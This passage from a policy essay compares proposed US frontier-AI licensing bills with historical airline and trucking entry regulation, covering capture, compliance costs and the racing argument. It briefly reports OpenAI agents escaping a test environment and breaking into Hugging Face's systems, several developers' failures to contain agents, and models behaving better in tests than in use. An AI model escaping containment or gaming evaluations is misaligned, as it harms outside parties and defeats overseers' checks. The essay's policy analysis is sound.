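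Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

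### What developers have supported

Companies have disagreed about licensing since 2023. At the hearing where Altman proposed it, IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing agencies. Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" for the United States to require government approval before a company released a powerful model.

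OpenAI published a new plan in June 2026, which Khan (2026) examined clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI accepted a mandatory government evaluation before release, but the evaluation would have a deadline and the government could not stop the release. The plan would therefore require a review before release but not a licence. In early December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

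Anthropic publicly endorsed California's law before the governor signed it. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that under this bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have one, and would let the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

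### The same questions for each measure

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a developer needs before release | Who could stop a model | Proof and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Nothing, though it may offer up to 30 days' access | Nobody under the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | The order creates no right to sue |
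| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | A published safety report, but no approval | Nobody in advance | No approval to appeal |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In committee | A published report, but no approval | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Secretary must justify the order, and the developer can go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | No approval | A court, at the government's request | Government must show imminent catastrophic risk |
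| Senate draft | No published text | Still under negotiation | The government, if the model is unsafe | Developer may have to show reasonable steps, and could go to court |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A government test against federal standards | Commerce Secretary, if the danger is unacceptable | Developer must meet the standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Approval | The approving agency | Developer must win approval |
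| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | No approval available for banned systems | The ban applies to everyone | No applicant could qualify |

Only the MONITOR Act would clearly create a licence. The SAFE AI Act and the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make pre-release review mandatory, while the White House order makes it voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, and Anthropic's draft would create emergency powers. The state laws and the Great American AI Act are mainly about disclosure.

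None of these measures makes approval depend on whether the market needs another developer. The closest is the FRONTIER Act's standard that a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. If ten existing models could do the same work, an assessor might decide that an eleventh would bring little benefit and therefore tolerate less risk from it. But the bill refers to the benefits of the model itself, not to what it adds to the models people already have. It also weighs those benefits against deaths and damage, which would not include an existing developer's lost sales.

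Under the White House order and the FRONTIER Act, competitors have no formal part in decisions about a particular model, unlike airlines and truckers under the old transport laws. Like anyone else, they could comment when the Commerce Department drafted the general rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer can request a hearing on an emergency order, and the Commerce Secretary is the opposing party.

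The FRONTIER Act sets no limit on the number of developers and has no grandfather right, but it gives existing developers somewhat more time to comply. A company that is already large when the bill passes would have a year to publish its safety framework and arrange its first audit. One that became large two years later would have 90 days, although it could see from its own revenue and spending that the rules would soon apply.

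## Whether the airline and trucking record applies to frontier AI

After Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, critics soon compared the idea with the old regulatory agencies. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the economist Bruce Yandle applies his decades-old theory that regulation lasts when two groups want it for different reasons. Baptists want to ban Sunday liquor sales because they think the sales are wrong, and bootleggers want the ban because it closes their legal competitors for a day. In AI, the Baptists are people who fear the technology, and the bootleggers may be the leading developers. Yandle cites the Interstate Commerce Commission's control of prices, entry and service as an earlier case. Boehm's *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation* (2024), also in Reason, uses the Commission as a warning against a new technology regulator.

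Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that the internet had flourished because lawmakers rejected "inefficient old regulatory models" that held back competition. He wants existing agencies to handle AI in their own fields, and notes that the country never had a "Federal Computer Commission". R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues that an agency with only one industry to regulate is the easiest to capture, because both the agency and the industry want to avoid disruption. Lawmakers also lack expertise, so they turn to the leading companies for help with the rules. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes the results as "guardrails that double as moats".

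The argument does not depend on bad faith. A later R Street Institute essay accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that a company may share their worries. Members of the Civil Aeronautics Board may have been just as sincere. A sincere company can still end up proposing rules that it already meets and a newcomer would struggle to meet, and people who have not yet started a company have no lobbyists to object.

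Leading developers have helped shape the rules. Khan points out that OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation the same week Altman met congressional leaders. But since Altman changed his mind about licensing, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly asked for something weaker, whereas most trunk airlines fought to keep the Board's power to refuse newcomers. If the leading developers thought a licence was their best protection, they would probably not work so hard to avoid one. They could still benefit from milder rules that cost their competitors more.

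### Need, objections, delay and prices

The need test was the main barrier to new airlines, and no current AI proposal contains one. Something similar could still develop if an agency had too few testers and had to choose which models to examine first. It might put a well-known company's model ahead of another chatbot from an unknown company. Developers would then compete for the testers' time, much as airlines competed in the Board's hearings. Testing models in the order they arrive would avoid this, though an urgent security update might have to wait behind a trivial one.

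Competitors have no formal right to object under the White House review or the FRONTIER Act, but they can complain informally. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that another private organisation had raised the claims about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The public learned of this only from the press. The complaint may have been right, and another company may be well placed to find such a flaw. But when a trucker protested an application, the applicant could see the protest and answer it, and a court could later read the record.

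Londoño opposes licensing but thinks the present arrangement may be worse, because a licence set up by Congress would at least require public reasons and allow appeals. The left-leaning Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. On this point, the transport record is a stronger warning about the informal review already in use than about most of the bills.

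Delay could do more damage in AI than it did in transport. If a newcomer's model would be ahead of its competitors for nine months, a six-month review would use up two-thirds of that time. For an airline that went on to fly a route for twenty years, a six-month wait would equal only 2.5 percent of its time in service. Developers also update their systems weekly or even daily, so R Street argues that many formal reviews would be out of date before officials finished them.

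Established companies can wait more easily because they already have approved products to sell, and they may also wait less. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that a drug company with a good reputation with the regulator can expect a faster decision and a better chance of approval. The government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 12 days, but this is weak evidence of how long an unknown company would wait.

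The AI proposals also lack price control. Truckers could charge high rates because the Commission kept out newcomers and suspended many rate cuts. Nothing in the AI bills would stop a developer from undercutting its competitors. The later R Street essay reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI had fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Licensing could still raise prices if it left very few developers, but those developers would have to keep prices high without an agency to block price cuts.

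The nearest equivalent to the truckers' rate bureaus would be meetings about safety. In *Reason*, Yandle worries that regulatory "sandboxes", in which developers try out new products alongside officials and advisers, could let companies learn what their competitors are building. Developers also have good reasons to share information about dangerous flaws. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that companies that do so directly risk breaking antitrust law, and suggests that a government or private body pass the information on. The rate bureaus kept their antitrust immunity for about sixty years, so it would be wise to limit any exemption for AI developers to test results and incidents, and exclude prices and release dates.

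### What compliance costs a small developer

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour large companies if much of its cost is fixed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a licence costs each developer $10 million a year for audits, security staff and lawyers. The last column shows what happens if Congress exempts developers with budgets under $500 million.

| Developer's yearly budget | Cost as a share of budget, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
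|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $200 million | 5% | 0 |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the licence costs the smallest developer a fifth of its budget and the billion-dollar developer 1 percent. The real gap could be wider, because large developers already do some of this work. Carpenter and Ezell mention that, before any law required it, OpenAI and Anthropic had set up teams or positions to document how they assess catastrophic risks.

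The exemption removes the burden on small companies but creates a problem at the threshold. A developer that raises its budget from $499 million to $500 million takes on $10 million in costs. Federal Express flew its small jets in pairs because of a similar threshold. Congress could reduce this problem by adding duties gradually as a company grows. The exemption also leaves small companies' models unexamined, and some of those models may be dangerous.

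A law's reach depends on whether its threshold measures the model or the company. The cost of training at a given scale falls quickly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on early safety laws, cites a projection that training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 but $31 million by 2029. A threshold fixed at that level, like the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, would therefore reach smaller and smaller companies.

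A computing-power threshold could also miss powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less computing power than the usual threshold. They propose regulating large developers as companies instead. For example, the law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. It would apply to everything the company does that affects safety, including how it guards its technical secrets and screens its staff.

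This would avoid disputes like the ones truckers had over which goods their certificates covered. A developer that needs approval for each model would have to argue about when an update becomes a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a covered developer report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it has found, and again before any major decision that could create serious risk, whatever it calls the product. They leave open how strict the duties should be, so their proposal could fit either a disclosure law or a licence.

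A company might split itself up to stay under the spending limit, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a more serious objection is that dangerous abilities could spread to many smaller developers. They admit they have no very good answer to it.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Entry control in transport mainly hurt people who bought tickets or shipped freight, whereas the harms that AI safety rules are meant to prevent could fall on people who never used the product. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not protect itself by choosing a different supplier, as customers can when a developer charges too much.

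This is a good reason for safety rules, which transport also had. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2026 that Congress should model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, with tests, audits, and the power to block or reverse an unsafe release. The FAA never applied a need test, so the harm the Board did is weak evidence against the kind of agency Amodei wants.

It is less certain that an AI agency could do the FAA's job. Carpenter and Ezell examine this using drug approval, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may sell a drug. The regulator can enforce its testing rules because a company that ignores them cannot sell its drug. It has less leverage after approval. Companies promised to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises.

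To run an approval system, a regulator must also be able to define the product, identify the companies, test for the danger, and notice when a company skips the tests or sells an unapproved product. A drug is a fixed molecule given to thousands of patients, and doctors know to look for harms such as liver damage, but an AI model can change after release, and its worst outcomes may never have happened before. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

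Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for frontier AI. The American drug law of 1906 let officials remove products from sale but did not require approval for most drugs. Congress added approval before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug worked only in 1962. AI regulators could learn from lighter rules in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a country may not have the chance to learn gradually if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

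Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, wants standards and a new agency but no licences. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he draws on his experience with more than three million radio licences. Broadcast licences were originally meant partly to promote competition and a variety of voices, but the industry gradually got the duties attached to them weakened or removed while companies kept their exclusive rights. The government also had a reason to limit the number of radio stations, since two on the same frequency interfere with each other, whereas AI has no comparable shortage of space.

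As an alternative, Wheeler describes how the FCC regulated Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy. The toy gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's technical criteria, but the agency did not dictate its design or limit how many companies could sell toys. This supports his view that a government can set standards without granting exclusive rights. However, requiring the toy to meet a standard is also close to a fitness test. If a model could cause irreversible harm, someone would have to check it before release, and a rule that forbids release until the model passes is in practice a licence.

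### Billions to enter, and developers outside the licence

Trucking was cheap to enter. Starting an airline cost more, but in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee on airline competition, Stout called the barriers to entry relatively low and argued that the Board had used tools developed for natural monopolies, markets that one supplier can serve most cheaply. Frontier AI is much harder to enter. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten American firms building such systems. The top tier of the 2026 FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

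At that scale, a $10 million compliance bill would keep out few companies that could otherwise afford to compete. Having no licensing requirement would not guarantee competition. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* describes how Congress opened telecommunications to new competitors in 1996, but the largest companies won over time.

High costs also make each newcomer more valuable, because few others could take its place. If the Commission wrongly turned away one trucker, a shipper on a busy route might still have twenty others to choose from. Wrongly blocking the sixth serious AI developer would remove a much larger share of the competition. The market was still competitive in August 2026, when the Center for American Progress described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly ahead but also listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as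 frontier developers. R Street's later essay found that five or six companies had held the lead at different times, with about ten more close behind.

Foreign developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could compete with licensed developers as the exempt truckers competed with regulated ones. Customers could switch to them if licensed developers raised prices or became slow to improve, and researchers could compare the two groups to estimate how much licensing had affected prices and improvement. Wheeler expected open models to become "pirate AI", like the unlicensed radio station his agency once found in a Brooklyn attic.

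Truckers exempt from entry control still had to follow federal safety rules. An American licence would not bind a developer in China, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Outsiders made transport cheaper without making it noticeably more dangerous, but in AI they could defeat the purpose of the licence. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) concludes that the United States should require its developers to open their safety records to examiners, as banks do, rather than ask permission before each release. But a bank depends on a charter and the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad or publish its model.

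Koonin also doubts that anyone could detect hidden development, because training a model in a rented data centre can look like forecasting the weather. Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful, because the largest training runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice them. The two views partly concern projects of different sizes. Koonin's example is a medium-sized model, and a project costing billions of dollars would be harder to hide.

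### The case for fewer developers

Most critics of licensing assume that more competition is good, but someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may disagree. Koonin describes a paper in which the historian Niall Ferguson argues that unrestrained races between leading companies, and between the United States and China, are dangerous enough to justify arms control. Ferguson proposes an agreement between the two countries, but the same reasoning can support limiting the number of companies.

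Careful testing takes time, and a developer that delays a release to test may lose its lead. A developer whose only competitor is a year behind can take that time, but one with ten competitors a month behind may decide not to. More developers also mean more chances for one of them to make a disastrous mistake. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 percent a year, and with twenty it is about 18 percent. If there were fewer companies, thieves would have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from, and officials could more easily watch every company. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work only where an industry has few firms.

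Steamboat accidents show that racing can kill. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes the Moselle, which held the speed record between Cincinnati and St. Louis when its boilers exploded in 1838, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. In 1852 the Henry Clay, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked while racing another steamboat on the Hudson, and at least 70 people died.

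Congress responded with safety rules and did not limit the number of steamboats. The 1838 law required inspectors to check that boats were safe but did not define "safe", and judges struggled to find inspectors who understood steamboats and had no financial stake in them. In 1852 Congress set detailed standards for boilers and made pilots and engineers prove their competence, but it did not forbid racing. It created a national inspection service in 1871. The account relies on individual disasters, so it is hard to tell how much each law helped.

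The argument for having fewer AI developers, like the 1930s argument about destructive competition, is that competition makes companies neglect safety and newcomers make this worse. But after 1978, airlines faced many new competitors without becoming measurably more dangerous, because the safety rules remained. If every AI developer has to pass the same test, none can gain by skipping it, and the number of developers matters less. The comparison is less reassuring if nobody knows how to test for the danger. Also, aviation regulators could learn from crashes that killed dozens or hundreds of people, while an AI catastrophe might be far larger and happen without smaller accidents first.

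Evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Researchers could check whether developers spend less time on testing, or have more accidents, when a competitor is about to release a similar model. If they find no difference, racing is a poor reason to limit entry. If they find one, they could check whether compulsory testing removes it.

They could also compare the safety records of large and small developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed serious failures to contain their AI agents, according to LawAI. Keeping out newcomers would not have prevented these failures. But large developers have some of the most capable models and may disclose more, so their incidents do not prove that small developers are safer.

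A proposal's terms also help show whether it is a sincere attempt to slow the race. The leading companies set the pace, so a sincere attempt should restrict them too, for example by limiting how fast any developer may scale up. A plan that gives them automatic licences and lets them go as fast as they like, while closing the industry to others, protects them without slowing the race. A limit on American companies would also do little to slow the race if Chinese developers kept going at full speed.

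### Designing a licence with the transport record in mind

If Congress creates a licence, it could forbid the agency from considering how many developers already exist or how a newcomer would affect their income. This would rule out the reasoning the Board used against North American Airlines. Even if good evidence for the racing argument appeared, the agency could not limit the number of developers unless Congress passed a new law. That is slow, but the agency that regulates an industry probably should not decide whether to close it to newcomers.

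Competitors could submit technical evidence, as anyone could, but would have no right to a hearing or to sue over another company's approval. Trucking law already limits competitors in a similar way. The public would lose a check on careless approvals, because competitors have the knowledge and money to challenge them. Congress could instead let people at risk of harm challenge approvals, though a competitor might pay them to do it.

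Deadlines would have helped applicants such as World Airways. It is harder to decide what should happen when the agency misses one. In 1978 Congress could let overdue route cases be decided by default, because the worst likely result was an unnecessary flight. Automatic approval of an AI model could be much more dangerous, while automatic refusal would let the agency block a developer by doing nothing. One compromise is to allow the agency a single short extension if it gives written reasons that a court can review. Even then, officials short of time may approve a model they have not properly tested, or refuse it as a precaution.

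Published standards, which the White House review still lacks, would let a new developer find out what it has to prove before it spends the money. But developers could train a model to pass a known test without making it safer, and a detailed test of hacking or weapons knowledge could help an attacker. The agency could publish what a model must not be able to do and the level of evidence it requires, but keep the test questions secret.

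Outsiders could check both the models and the agency. Courts sometimes corrected the Board and the Commission, but often years too late to help the applicant. Ball would have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, so that no single body controls access. Developers who joined his voluntary plan would get protection from some lawsuits over what their users do. But a developer could look for the most lenient certifier, so the government would have to supervise the certifiers. Like the judges who appointed steamboat inspectors, the government may have trouble finding experts who do not work for the industry.

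Finally, the licensing requirement could expire after perhaps five years unless Congress renews it. The Board had a closing date and shut a decade before the Commission, which had none. An expiry date would make Congress review the evidence once people know more about the risks and who has gained from licensing. But it would also give licensed companies a regular occasion to lobby for better terms, and the safety rules could lapse during an unrelated fight in Congress, just when models had become more dangerous.
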